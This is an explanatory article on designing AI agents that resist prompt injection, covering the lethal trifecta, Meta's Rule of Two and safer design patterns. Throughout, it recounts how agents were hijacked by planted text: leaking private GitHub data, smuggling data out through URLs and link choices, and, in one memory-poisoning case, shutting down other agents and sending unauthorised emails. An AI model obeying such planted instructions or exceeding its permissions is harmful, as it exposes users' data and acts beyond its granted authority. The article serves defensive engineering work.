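# Teaching developers which AI agent designs are acceptable and which are risky

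## How harmless capabilities combine into a risky agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and calling tools over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can search a mailbox, open a file, change a database record and send a message, deciding the order of those steps as it goes. Engineers decide what each agent can read and do, and most of the abilities they give it are harmless on their own. But some combinations let an outsider steal data or cause damage without breaking into anything, and a developer who checks each ability separately will miss the risk. How developers can learn to recognise these combinations, and how much of that burden should fall on them at all, are new and unsettled questions in AI security.

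### What an agent consists of

The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says that "agent" has no settled definition and uses a description close to the one above. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, emphasizes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. In its example, an agent files travel receipts by transcribing each photo, picking out the amount and the vendor, and submitting the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy from a shared drive, a step nobody scripted.

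A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. The model receives each tool's name, a short description and a list of inputs, and selects a tool based on its description. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. The model only produces text, so the harness carries out its tool requests and returns the results. A session is one run of the agent with one continuous context, which is the text available to the model. The context contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned so far.

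Many developers now connect tools through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created and later gave to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. The Model Context Protocol documentation compares the standard to a USB-C port. A service offers its tools through a program called an MCP server, and any agent that supports the standard can use them. This makes it very easy to give an agent a new capability.

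A developer determines what an agent can do by choosing which data it can access, whose text it will read, which actions it can take, and which of those actions need a person's approval. OpenAI's guidance for companies that deploy agents uses the term "reach" for a partly overlapping set: the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take, and the destinations it can get to. The choice about whose text the agent reads is the easiest to make without noticing. For example, a tool that fetches the user's email also fetches messages from strangers.

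### Instructions hidden in content

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. The attacker does not need a password. According to McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, the agent follows the planted instructions with the user's privileges, and the user never sees the attack.

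*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the standard explanation of why a model does not simply ignore instructions planted in the text it reads. Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and the operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. The harness can mark which part came from where, but the marks sit in the same sequence, and the model has only a learned tendency to treat the parts accordingly. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no comparably firm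 separation.

A better-trained model would still face a second difficulty, which *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with an example. Suppose a document contains a line asking the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, that line is part of the content to summarise. If the user asked the agent to carry out what the document says, the same line is a legitimate instruction. A filter that looks only at the wording cannot tell these cases apart. The sender can matter as much, since an emailed request for confidential figures may be routine from a colleague and an attack from anyone else. Developers have made models much harder to fool, but the models still do not resist reliably, and an attacker can keep rephrasing.

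An agent's risk grows with what it is allowed to do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists three ways securing an agent differs from securing a chatbot: the agent acts with delegated authority, carries memories and partial plans from step to step, and interacts with untrusted environments. A prompt injection that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent take a harmful action.

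### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report, on a typical public repository. Anyone can also read a public repository's pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent do all of this on the user's behalf.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an outsider could exploit an agent's combined capabilities. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and one public one, a small Pacman game. On the public repository, they filed an issue containing instructions meant for an agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked an agent to look at the open issues, a routine request for a programmer. The agent was Claude Desktop running Claude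 4 Opus, a leading model at the time.

The agent fetched the issues, which brought the planted text into its context. It followed that text, reading the private repositories and writing what it found into a new pull request on the public one. This made public the names of private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America. Security people call this exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. The researchers ran the attack on their own demonstration repositories, so it had no real victim. Invariant also sold scanners for this kind of flaw, which is a reason for some caution about its remedies but little reason to doubt its account of how the attack works.

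The leak could happen only because the agent could read text from strangers, access private data, and publish. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of leak, but each removal limits the agent in a different way.

A developer can first limit the text from strangers that reaches the agent. In December GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode to its server, which withholds issues, comments and pull requests in public repositories when the people who wrote them lack push access, the right to change the code. The planted issue then never reaches the model. GitHub also began to strip invisible characters and hidden markup from incoming text by default, but this is a weaker measure because it doesn't block instructions in plain sight. In lockdown mode, the agent can no longer do jobs that consist of reading what strangers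 write. GitHub's documentation lists sorting incoming issues and detecting spam among the uses for which a developer may have to turn the mode off.

Another option is to remove the agent's access to private data. An agent that can open only the public repository may still obey the planted text, but it has no private data to leak. Invariant proposed a rule that makes the harness refuse calls to any other repository once the agent has touched one in a session. The owner can still work on private code in a separate session. This remedy has limits for coding agents in general. Software Mansion's *Security*, a chapter in a course for developers, notes that such agents exist to work on private material, such as a company's code or the contents of someone's laptop. It adds that an agent with nothing to steal can still do work for an attacker at the owner's expense.

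The remaining option is to remove the agent's ability to publish. The agent can then read private repositories, but the text stays in its context. The developer has to block every route out, since Willison notes that a request to a web address, an image that loads or a link the user clicks can all carry data out. In August, GitHub (2025) had already begun to scan the inputs of tool calls in public repositories and block calls that contain exposed secrets. Such scanners look for things like passwords and access keys, so they would probably have missed the sentence about somebody's salary that leaked in the demonstration.

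The developer's choice about approvals also matters here. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, and an attentive user might well have wondered why reading public issues required opening a private repository. Invariant remarks that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the high rate does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

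### Why code review misses the risk

A code review of GitHub's server would have found no fault that mattered here. The server listed issues, read repositories and opened pull requests as intended, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reported that the attack used no bug in it. The agent could see the private repositories because the server used the user's account. Invariant concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server. Lockdown mode, a server setting that came about half a year later, qualifies that conclusion. It can remove one of the three capabilities for owners who turn it on and can do without issues from strangers.

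Tools that each pass their own security check can still be risky in combination. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends requests over the web. Together they let an agent read an internal document and post it to an outside server. A combination can also go wrong without data leaving the organisation. In another of the paper's examples, a database tool handles confidential records under strict access controls, but a planning tool cleared only for less sensitive material receives those records without the controls.

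A reviewer also has no fixed sequence of steps to inspect, because the model picks the sequence while it runs. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to find a patch for a bug. It searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is sensible for the task, but together they execute a stranger's code on the user's machine. The paper reports 365 confirmed vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications, 302 of which needed more than one tool. That proportion may be too high, because the program used to find them was built to look for chains of tools.

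Timing is another problem, because the hostile part of an indirect injection is data that arrives after the review is over. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README, the introductory file of a repository, into the model's context. Checking signatures, fixing versions and reading source code protect against malicious code but don't catch text like this. Checking the log afterwards may not help much either, since it records a successful call that the agent had permission to make.

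*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests agent skills both alone and in combination. Skills are installable add-ons containing written instructions, settings and sometimes scripts. In one set of tests, the researchers paired a skill that could only look things up with a skill that could act, and counted a trial as harmful only if it changed something in a mock environment. Harm was close to zero when the skills were used alone, but occurred in up to 33.6% of trials when they were combined. In another set, the agent mistook advisory text from one skill, such as a remark that a request appeared to have documentation, for permission to take the next step, and risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%. These results show that skills that appear harmless when tested separately can cause harm together, but they don't indicate how often working agents fail,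 because the tests ran in sandboxes on cases designed for the purpose.

### How one added tool can change the verdict

Because the risk comes from the combination of capabilities, a sound design can become risky without any change to its existing parts. Suppose a support agent, similar to one OpenAI discusses, summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. It reads private records and text written by customers, any of whom could have planted instructions in it. As long as a member of staff reads and sends each draft, and the agent has no other way to send data out, a planted instruction can spoil a draft but cannot deliver the records to anyone. A colleague then adds a tool that looks up web pages so that the agent can check product details. Even if the tool's code is flawless, a web request can carry data in its address, so the agent now has all three capabilities: it can read private records,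 read untrusted text and send data out. A reviewer may miss this because the change itself is only a few lines about product pages.

Schneider and colleagues turn this into a rule that a machine can apply. Each tool is labeled by the most sensitive data it handles, which can be Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted, in increasing order of sensitivity. The session takes the highest label among its tools: C = max(C₁, …, Cₙ). If C is Confidential or above and any tool can send data outside, the system refuses the combination. Adding a tool can raise C but never lower it, so the rules on a session can only become stricter, and approval of the smaller agent does not carry over to the larger one.

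Checking the new tool against each old one is not enough either, because some conflicts appear only across the whole set. In an example from the same paper, one tool is allowed to run in network zones A and B, a second in B and C, and a third in A and C. Any two of them share a zone, but the three have no zone in common.

The change can be as small as a line of configuration. GitHub's server lets developers load tools individually or in ready-made groups. In GitHub's example, a developer needs two tools, one to read files and one to read pull requests. Loading the two groups that contain them enables 27 tools, which increases the number of possible pairs from one to 351.

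An agent can become risky even when its developer changes nothing. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does at any time after the developer approves it. Memory can also carry an injection between sessions. Chang and colleagues describe a malicious rule that enters memory in one session and returns in a later one looking like trusted guidance. This is a problem for any check that examines sessions one at a time, including Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which counts risky properties within a session.

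People who work on agent security propose four ways to deal with risky combinations of capabilities. The first is to teach every developer a short rule about which capabilities must not be combined in an unsupervised agent. The second is to teach developers to analyse a design by tracing who could get text into the agent and what that text could trigger, and then to choose a safer design. The third is to build safe defaults into the platforms, so that even a developer who has never heard of prompt injection ends up with a tolerably safe agent. The fourth is to have a program scan designs for dangerous combinations before release.

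## The case for teaching developers one short rule

A developer may take only a few minutes to decide whether to add a web lookup to a support agent, with no security specialist at hand. People who favour a short rule want developers to remember it when they make such decisions. Developers can count an agent's capabilities without knowing how a language model processes text or guessing what an attacker might write. In his weblog series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), Willison reports that he spent several years looking for clear ways to explain the danger to developers and found it "frustratingly difficult". The lethal trifecta is the explanation that has worked best for him.

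There is also a technical argument for restricting an agent's capabilities, which is that no filter reliably catches every planted instruction. Willison distrusts products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt after each failure. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the new attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. An agent with no way to send data out cannot leak it to an outsider, even after an attacker has taken control. For this reason Willison called Meta's version of the rule the best practical advice available while no defence is dependable.

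### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

In June 2025, Willison defined the trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication in broad terms. Untrusted content includes any text or image that an attacker controls and that could reach the model, and external communication includes any channel an attacker could use to steal the data. He advises people who combine tools to avoid the trifecta entirely. The makers of products such as Slack, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot had mostly fixed reported leaks by blocking the channel that let data out, but they cannot do that for a set of tools that someone else has combined.

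Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company released on 31 October, sets a limit. Until research yields a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can "process untrustworthy inputs".
- B: it can "have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- C: it can "change state or communicate externally".

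Meta names a design by the letters it keeps. An AB agent reads untrusted input and private data but cannot freely act or communicate.

Changing state means altering something, such as deleting a record, placing an order or editing a configuration. Suppose an agent reads bug reports from the public and can change settings on a company's live servers, but can't send data outside the company. An attacker could plant a bug report that makes the agent take the service down. This agent lacks part of the trifecta, but it has all three properties in Meta's rule. Willison welcomed the change because his version covers only data theft, and he considers some of the other harms nastier.

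*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which proposes using a programming language's compiler to restrict agents, similarly divides injections that do real damage into those that move private data somewhere it should not go and those that trigger an action outside the agent's permitted capabilities. The second group is a little too narrow, since the agent in the bug-report example has permission to change the settings. Meta's third property also covers permitted actions.

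Meta took the name and form of its rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's guideline dates from 2019, according to *Chromium Docs* (Willison, 2025). *The Rule Of 2* allows a piece of code at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, high privilege, and a language such as C++ that does not protect the program's memory from corruption by a malformed file. The Chrome security team generally refuses a change that combines all three. The programmer can then switch to a safer language, verify cryptographically where the input comes from, or move the risky work into a sandbox, which is a process with few permissions. A sandboxed process might convert a PNG image into plain pixels before any privileged code touches it.

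Chromium's experience suggests that a large project can work for years with a rule that fits in one diagram, though the rule has needed a lot of support. Chromium's page defines each term at length, lists approved languages and exceptions, and states that some existing code breaks the rule. According to another Chromium document, insisting on the rule keeps Chrome's developers from shipping some features. Agent developers are in a weaker position than browser programmers because they cannot switch to a language model that is immune to planted instructions, and they may have no security team that can refuse a change.

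### Working through Meta's examples

Meta explains the rule with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new mail from anyone (A), searches the user's inbox (B) and sends replies (C). An attacker sends the user a spam message containing instructions for the agent to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because Email-Bot can do all three things.

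An AB repair leaves Email-Bot's reading unrestricted but limits its sending, so that it may write only to trusted recipients or a person must check each draft before it goes out. A BC repair limits the agent to reading mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the planted text never reaches it. An AC repair removes the agent's access to sensitive data and systems, for instance by running it in a test environment. The injection still reaches the agent, but the agent has no sensitive data to leak.

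Rebholz (2025), in *AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries*, criticizes each repair. Attackers often take over real email accounts and write to the victim's contacts, so mail from a friend may still be hostile. An email assistant without access to the user's email loses most of its purpose. Checking drafts shifts the burden to the user, which he says is known to fail. Rebholz's company offers a product for the design analysis he recommends, but his objections don't depend on it. However, he doesn't address half of the AB repair, the fixed list of recipients. That list works whether or not the user is paying attention, which makes it the most promising of Meta's suggestions for this agent.

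An agent can leak data even if it can only email approved recipients. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work that could email the user's own inbox without approval. The message could contain an image stored on an attacker's server. When the user opened the message, the request for the image could send the attacker links for downloading the user's files.

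Meta's other examples show that removing a property usually means controlling it. A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's personal details, so Meta classes it as AB. It can still make bookings, but a person must confirm each one. It can visit only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself. A research browser fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary sites, so Meta classes it as AC. It runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts and with little private information beyond the initial request.

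An internal coding agent changes a company's production systems with little human involvement, so it is a BC agent and must not read text from strangers. Meta suggests filtering everything that enters its context by author, and having people review material that the filter wrongly blocks. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's notes on Meta's post, calls this very difficult for code because programmers leave most of their changes unsigned, so the filter would have no reliable proof of authorship. The notes also point to a related problem in Email-Bot, where spam and private mail arrive in one inbox. Disconnecting the inbox would remove the untrusted input, but also the private data.

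### When a task needs all three properties

An agent can change configuration within a session. In Meta's example, it starts as AC and uses the internet with no access to anything private. When it needs internal systems, the harness disables its communication. Meta aims to break the chain in which planted text enters (A), the agent reaches something sensitive (B), and then acts or communicates (C).

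The switch has to be one-way because the web pages stay in the context. If the harness turned communication back on, an instruction on a page the agent read earlier could still make it send the internal data out. Meta's example covers only communication, but C also includes changing state, so the harness should also block changes to the internal systems. Otherwise, the same page could influence what the agent deletes.

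*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) includes a sample policy with a similar purpose, which bars the agent from reading confidential material without the user's confirmation if the most recent input is untrusted. Taken literally, the policy is weaker than Meta's rule, because a trusted message after a hostile one would lift the restriction even though the hostile text would still be in the context.

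If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta says that the agent must not run autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The alternative is to start a new session with a fresh context. That helps only if the planted text doesn't reach the new session, and a summary written by the first session can include it. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, said his only solution was to compress what passes between sessions and have a person review it, with a fixed data format where possible. Separate fields for a price and a date leave far less room for hidden instructions than a paragraph of prose.

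A developer can also divide the work between agents. *Fragments* (2026), a post on the software author Martin Fowler's website, repeats Korny Sietsma's advice to split tasks so that no single agent has all parts of the trifecta. The post treats this as an application of least privilege, the older security practice of giving each component only the permissions it needs. Handovers between agents need the same care as handovers between sessions.

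### Classifying the doubtful cases

The count is accurate only if each capability is classified correctly. Meta hopes that tools will one day come labeled with their properties, but for now the developer usually has to classify them, and some common capabilities are easy to misclassify.

Fetching a web page can send data out as well as bring it in, as with the support agent's product lookup. Willison recounts a demonstration by Abi Raghuram against Notion, a workplace notes service, in September 2025. A PDF contained instructions, in white text on a white background, for Notion's agent to join its user's client names and revenue figures into one web address and pass that address to the search tool. Because the search tool could send the data out, it gives an agent property C under Meta's rule, even though nobody would describe it as a tool for sending messages.

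Restricting which addresses an agent can open helps, but a loophole can defeat the restriction. Anthropic limited its Claude chat product to addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, which stops an agent from composing an address containing stolen data. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following them. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer one link at a time. Anthropic has since closed the loophole. The attack shows that an agent can send information by choosing between links that somebody else has written, so a developer should ask whether the agent can influence which request goes out, as well as what the request contains.

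An approved destination can also be unsafe. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, allowed connections to a short list of domains that included Anthropic's own. Willison describes how the security firm Prompt Armor got the agent to upload files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's domain, where the attacker could retrieve them.

Whether a document is trusted input depends on who can write in it. Strangers often supply part of the contents of a company's internal customer database. In an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, which Willison also recounts, instructions planted through a public web form for sales enquiries took effect when an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry. By the same reasoning, an internal document is untrusted input if outsiders can edit it or a colleague pastes customers' emails into it. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's Chrome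 team similarly warns developers that a trusted tool can return hostile text if its results include comments, reviews or forum posts.

Applied strictly, this test classifies much ordinary business data as untrusted. In the frontpage copy of the thread, Willison says that anything an attacker might be able to fill in is untrusted. Another commenter replies that any customer database that has ever stored an email then fails the test, although a business may consider it its most trusted source. Willison's answer is still correct for security, but it means few developers can plausibly claim that their agent lacks property A.

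If an agent has memory, the count also depends on its earlier sessions. mbgsec asks whether "change state" includes changes to an agent's own notes, which Meta's wording leaves open. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives a reason to include them. In one of its case studies, an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" and link to it from its memory file. The outsider could still edit the document, and later added invented holidays with special instructions. Following these, the agent tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails.

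A cautious developer would therefore treat writing to memory as a change of state, and treat anything saved during a session with untrusted input as untrusted in later sessions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* describes how a harness could help enforce this by labeling each source, checking the label before the agent saves anything, and refusing by default to write to memory that several users share.

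### Whether two properties are safe

Meta's original diagram showed three overlapping circles, with "Danger" in the centre and "Safe" wherever only two circles met. Willison praised the rule in a post of 2 November 2025, but he later added the objection that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. He also saw that an exception for this pair would undermine the simplicity that made the rule attractive. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B, the private-data property, also includes access to any sensitive system. An agent with only A and C can therefore write and communicate freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

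Ayzenberg's reply fixes the rule's logic but makes the rule harder to apply. For example, an agent might read comments from the public and post on a company's social media account. It has no access to private data, so a developer who remembers B as "private data" will count two properties. On Ayzenberg's reading, the agent has all three, because the account is a sensitive system: a planted instruction could publish anything in the company's name. To count correctly, the developer must already realise that a hijacked post would matter, but a short rule is meant to help people who might not realise this.

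The other pairs leave some danger too. An AB agent cannot act on a planted instruction, but it can give its user a false answer that the user then acts on. Willison acknowledges this problem in the frontpage copy of the thread. A BC agent reads nothing from strangers but can still delete the wrong database by mistake. A commenter in the thread adds that the model itself may be untrustworthy, because somebody could have planted a hidden trigger in its training data. Meta's rule limits the worst results of prompt injection and isn't meant to prevent mistaken deletions by an agent that nobody has attacked.

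### Disagreement about which properties count

Developers should all learn the same rule, but TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* says that security specialists have no universal definition of the trifecta and often choose different sets of three properties. The alternatives it lists include an agent's power to change other company systems, its ability to improve itself, and unpredictable costs. The first resembles Meta's third property. Unpredictable costs have little to do with stopping an attacker, and a developer who included them among the three would have to leave out a property that does.

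Some variants differ only slightly. *ASTELD* (2026) attributes to Microsoft a version of the trifecta in which the agent can act on external services as well as communicate with them, which brings it close to Meta's rule. Others allow a design that Willison's version forbids. Nader Khalil of NVIDIA told the podcast Latent Space in March 2026 that an agent should have only two of three capabilities: file access, internet access, and the ability to write and run code. An agent with private files and internet access passes Khalil's test as long as it cannot run code. But internet access both exposes the agent to text from strangers and lets it send data out, so this agent has the complete lethal trifecta.

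Researchers have also changed the trifecta when turning it into something a program can check. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) uses the name for a combination of access to credentials, access to files and outgoing network connections. It leaves out untrusted content, which it treats as the way an attack arrives and not as a capability that a program can find in a skill. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy for an invented company under which no agent with permission to read the database may also have permission to send external email or make web requests. This policy is easy to enforce and stricter than Willison's rule. It stops an agent that reads only the company's own records from emailing a customer, even if no outsider can get text into the agent.

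### The rule's premise and its limits

As Meta words it, the rule applies only until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. That may take a long time, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks nobody will ever resolve the problem entirely (The Hacker News, 2025).

Anthropic made a more hopeful claim in August 2026. It had commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code in auto mode, where software decides whether to allow the agent's actions. According to Willison, none of 720 attack attempts, based on 72 scenarios, succeeded against three of Anthropic's current models. An Anthropic employee suggested the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

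Willison would like independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second one that steals the data. Later that month, Willison (2026) agreed with another researcher that coding agents at risk of attack are safe only in a sandbox, and that anyone who leaves them unattended should restrict their network access. The test results are a real improvement for one product, but they do not yet give a developer who builds a different agent, with other tools and perhaps another model, a reason to drop the rule.

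Critics also worry that a short rule gives false assurance. In the frontpage copy of the thread, the commenter ArcHound says the rule is inadequate even as a rule of thumb. He fears that security staff will have to argue against a "great approach" that managers have read about and like because it saves money. He proposes replacing "safe" with "danger" in the diagram and writing "OMG stop" in the centre.

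Much of the reply is already in Meta's post, which says that following the rule is not enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or attackers who use agents to produce spam. Nor does the rule prevent milder effects of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. A design that follows the rule can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it, so Meta wants further layers of defence and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. One of the post's authors describes the rule in the thread as a "minimum bar". When another commenter asks what the rule adds to the more general method of tracking untrusted data through a system, Willison defends it "purely as a communication tool".

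These limits answer the criticism for people who read the whole post, but the rule also circulates without them. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (4 November 2025), a summary of the post, repeats the three properties and the requirement for supervision. It omits Meta's section on limits, and its description of the diagram still has "Safe" wherever two circles overlap.

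## The case for teaching developers to analyse a design and choose a safer one

Two agents can have the same number of risky properties and deserve very different treatment. One agent reads bug reports from strangers, works on private code and opens draft changes for a programmer to review. Another reads emails from strangers, looks up payroll records and makes bank transfers. Both have all three properties in Meta's rule, so both need supervision, but a developer can't tell from the rule where to put it or how bad a failure could be. Advocates of teaching analysis want developers to work out what a planted instruction could make a particular agent do, then choose from a set of designs that prevent it. They expect this to allow more useful agents than a rule does and to catch dangers that counting properties misses.

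### Tracing a path through an agent

Security engineers call the result of such an analysis a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, how it could happen, and what would stop it. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) recommends established methods, such as Microsoft's STRIDE, for the full analysis and adds three terms for a quicker assessment. An agent's reachable surface, or reach, is everything it can read, do or contact. Its effective blast radius is the damage still possible when every enforced control works. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious result it can produce before another independent decision is required.

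The guide tells teams to trace the path from untrusted input to a consequential action, then identify the independent boundary that limits the effect. In its main example, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in private code. The agent may read the code, run company-approved tests and propose a change as a draft pull request, but it may not deploy anything to production.

The trace starts with the text the agent will read. A file in the repository might tell the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The developer assumes that the agent will obey, then works out each consequence. Installing the package could run a stranger's code, so a dependency policy has to block unapproved packages. Disabling the test could let unsafe code through, so the repository's settings have to reject that change. Anything else the agent writes stays a draft, because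 the agent has permission to propose changes but not to merge them. If the agent tries to send the code elsewhere, limits on outgoing network traffic help contain the attempt, and logs help the security team investigate it.

After these controls, the agent's effective blast radius is limited to wasting time or proposing a harmful change, and the most it can complete is a draft that waits for a person. A developer who had only counted properties might have asked the user to confirm every command, which wears down the user's attention. The trace shows that the most important decision is whether to merge.

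The same exercise can reveal harm that happens without an attacker. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Renewing it would keep the invoices moving, but would also commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. If the vendor and the amount are both permitted, the payment system would not block the renewal. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and a conventional program would stop because the renewal falls outside its rules. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require separate approval for a new commitment. Meta's rule would not prevent this harm because it deals only with attacks.

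A boundary is useful only if it still works after an attacker has fooled the model. An instruction in the agent's prompt fails this test, and so does a second model that can only recommend caution. OpenAI wants controls placed as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the payment system should enforce the spending threshold and the network should block unapproved destinations. Teams should then plant harmful instructions in otherwise useful material and check that the boundary still works.

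One boundary may also leave other paths open. For instance, requiring approval for a support agent's messages does not address a web lookup that can send data out, so the developer has to trace that route separately.

OpenAI wrote the guide for heads of security, so it is weaker evidence about what an ordinary developer can do. It gives no scale for scoring a blast radius. It also suggests modelling parts of a system, such as credentials, tools and the gateways that enforce policy, separately at first, which makes the work manageable but could hide dangerous combinations. The guide partly addresses this by telling teams to review each capability "alone and in combination" and to treat tests of combinations as a core part of security testing.

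### Deciding how much analysis a design needs

A developer can trace every path through some agents but not others. NVIDIA's 2025 framework, *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, sorts systems by how freely the model chooses the next step.

| Level | How the system chooses its steps | What NVIDIA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one call to one model | Ordinary security for a web service |
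| 1 | Several calls run in an order fixed in advance | Trace the data by hand and order the steps so that untrusted data does not enter sensitive tools |
| 2 | The model chooses between branches at fixed points, with no loops | List the paths, isolate or clean untrusted data, and consider human approval |
| 3 | The model freely chooses tools, repeats steps and revises its plan | Track untrusted data during the run, clean it, and consider human approval |

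The loop makes level 3 much harder. An agent that can choose any of five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰ possible sequences, or almost 10 million. Nobody can inspect them all, so the harness has to enforce a rule while the agent runs. In taint tracing, the harness marks a run as tainted once untrusted data enters, then blocks sensitive tools or asks for fresh approval. NVIDIA considers precise tracing at level 3 almost intractable, because a loop can carry the taint to any later step. The developer can instead treat everything after the first contact with untrusted data as tainted, much like the one-way switch in Meta's changing-configuration example, but this also blocks legitimate work.

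A higher autonomy level makes a system harder to analyse, but not necessarily more dangerous. NVIDIA finds that most of the risk comes from the tools. A fully autonomous agent without sensitive tools may be fairly safe if someone checks its output before using it, and a simple system with a sensitive tool may be safe if untrusted data cannot reach that tool. NVIDIA was still using the levels in July 2026, but they are not a common standard. The cloud provider AWS has its own four categories, which also depend on how connected an agent is. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the field lacks a shared vocabulary for autonomy.

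*From Prompts to Pwns*, a conference talk by two NVIDIA researchers (Lynch and Harang, 2025), gives a simpler pattern that developers without much security training can look for. The system takes in untrusted input, processes it with a component that an attacker can manipulate, and passes the result to a tool. That component is usually a language model. Lynch and Harang advise developers to assume that prompt injection will succeed and to minimise autonomy wherever they can. If a fixed sequence of steps will do the job, a developer should prefer it to an agent that chooses its own steps, because a colleague can then check the whole flow.

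### Six designs that limit what untrusted text can do

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns that developers can use to close a dangerous path once they have found it. The researchers, from Google, IBM, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can give reliable guarantees. Their patterns suit agents with narrower jobs and share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

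The action-selector is the strictest design. The model translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and never receives the results. A shop's chatbot might do little more than link customers to their last order or the password settings. Text planted in an order record can't influence the model because the record never reaches it. But the developer has to foresee every useful request, and the agent can't use the model to assess anything it retrieves.

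A plan-then-execute agent chooses all its tool calls before it reads any results. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add another tool call, though it can change the text of the email. The agent also can't change its plan when a result calls for a different step. Broad tools weaken the protection. If the plan includes commands for finding and moving files, a planted instruction might get sensitive files copied to a public network drive.

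The map-reduce pattern handles many documents by giving each one to a separate model that has no harmful tools. Each model returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no to whether a file is an invoice. Ordinary code, or another model that sees only these answers, then combines them. A hostile file can cause its own misclassification but cannot affect how the agent handles the other files. If the agent must then email the invoices to the accounts department, it has to attach them without a tool-using model reading their contents. Otherwise, a hostile file could influence what the agent does. The developer or user also has to decide in advance what to ask about every document, so an agent that summarises product reviews, for example, may miss a drawback that fits none of the chosen categories.

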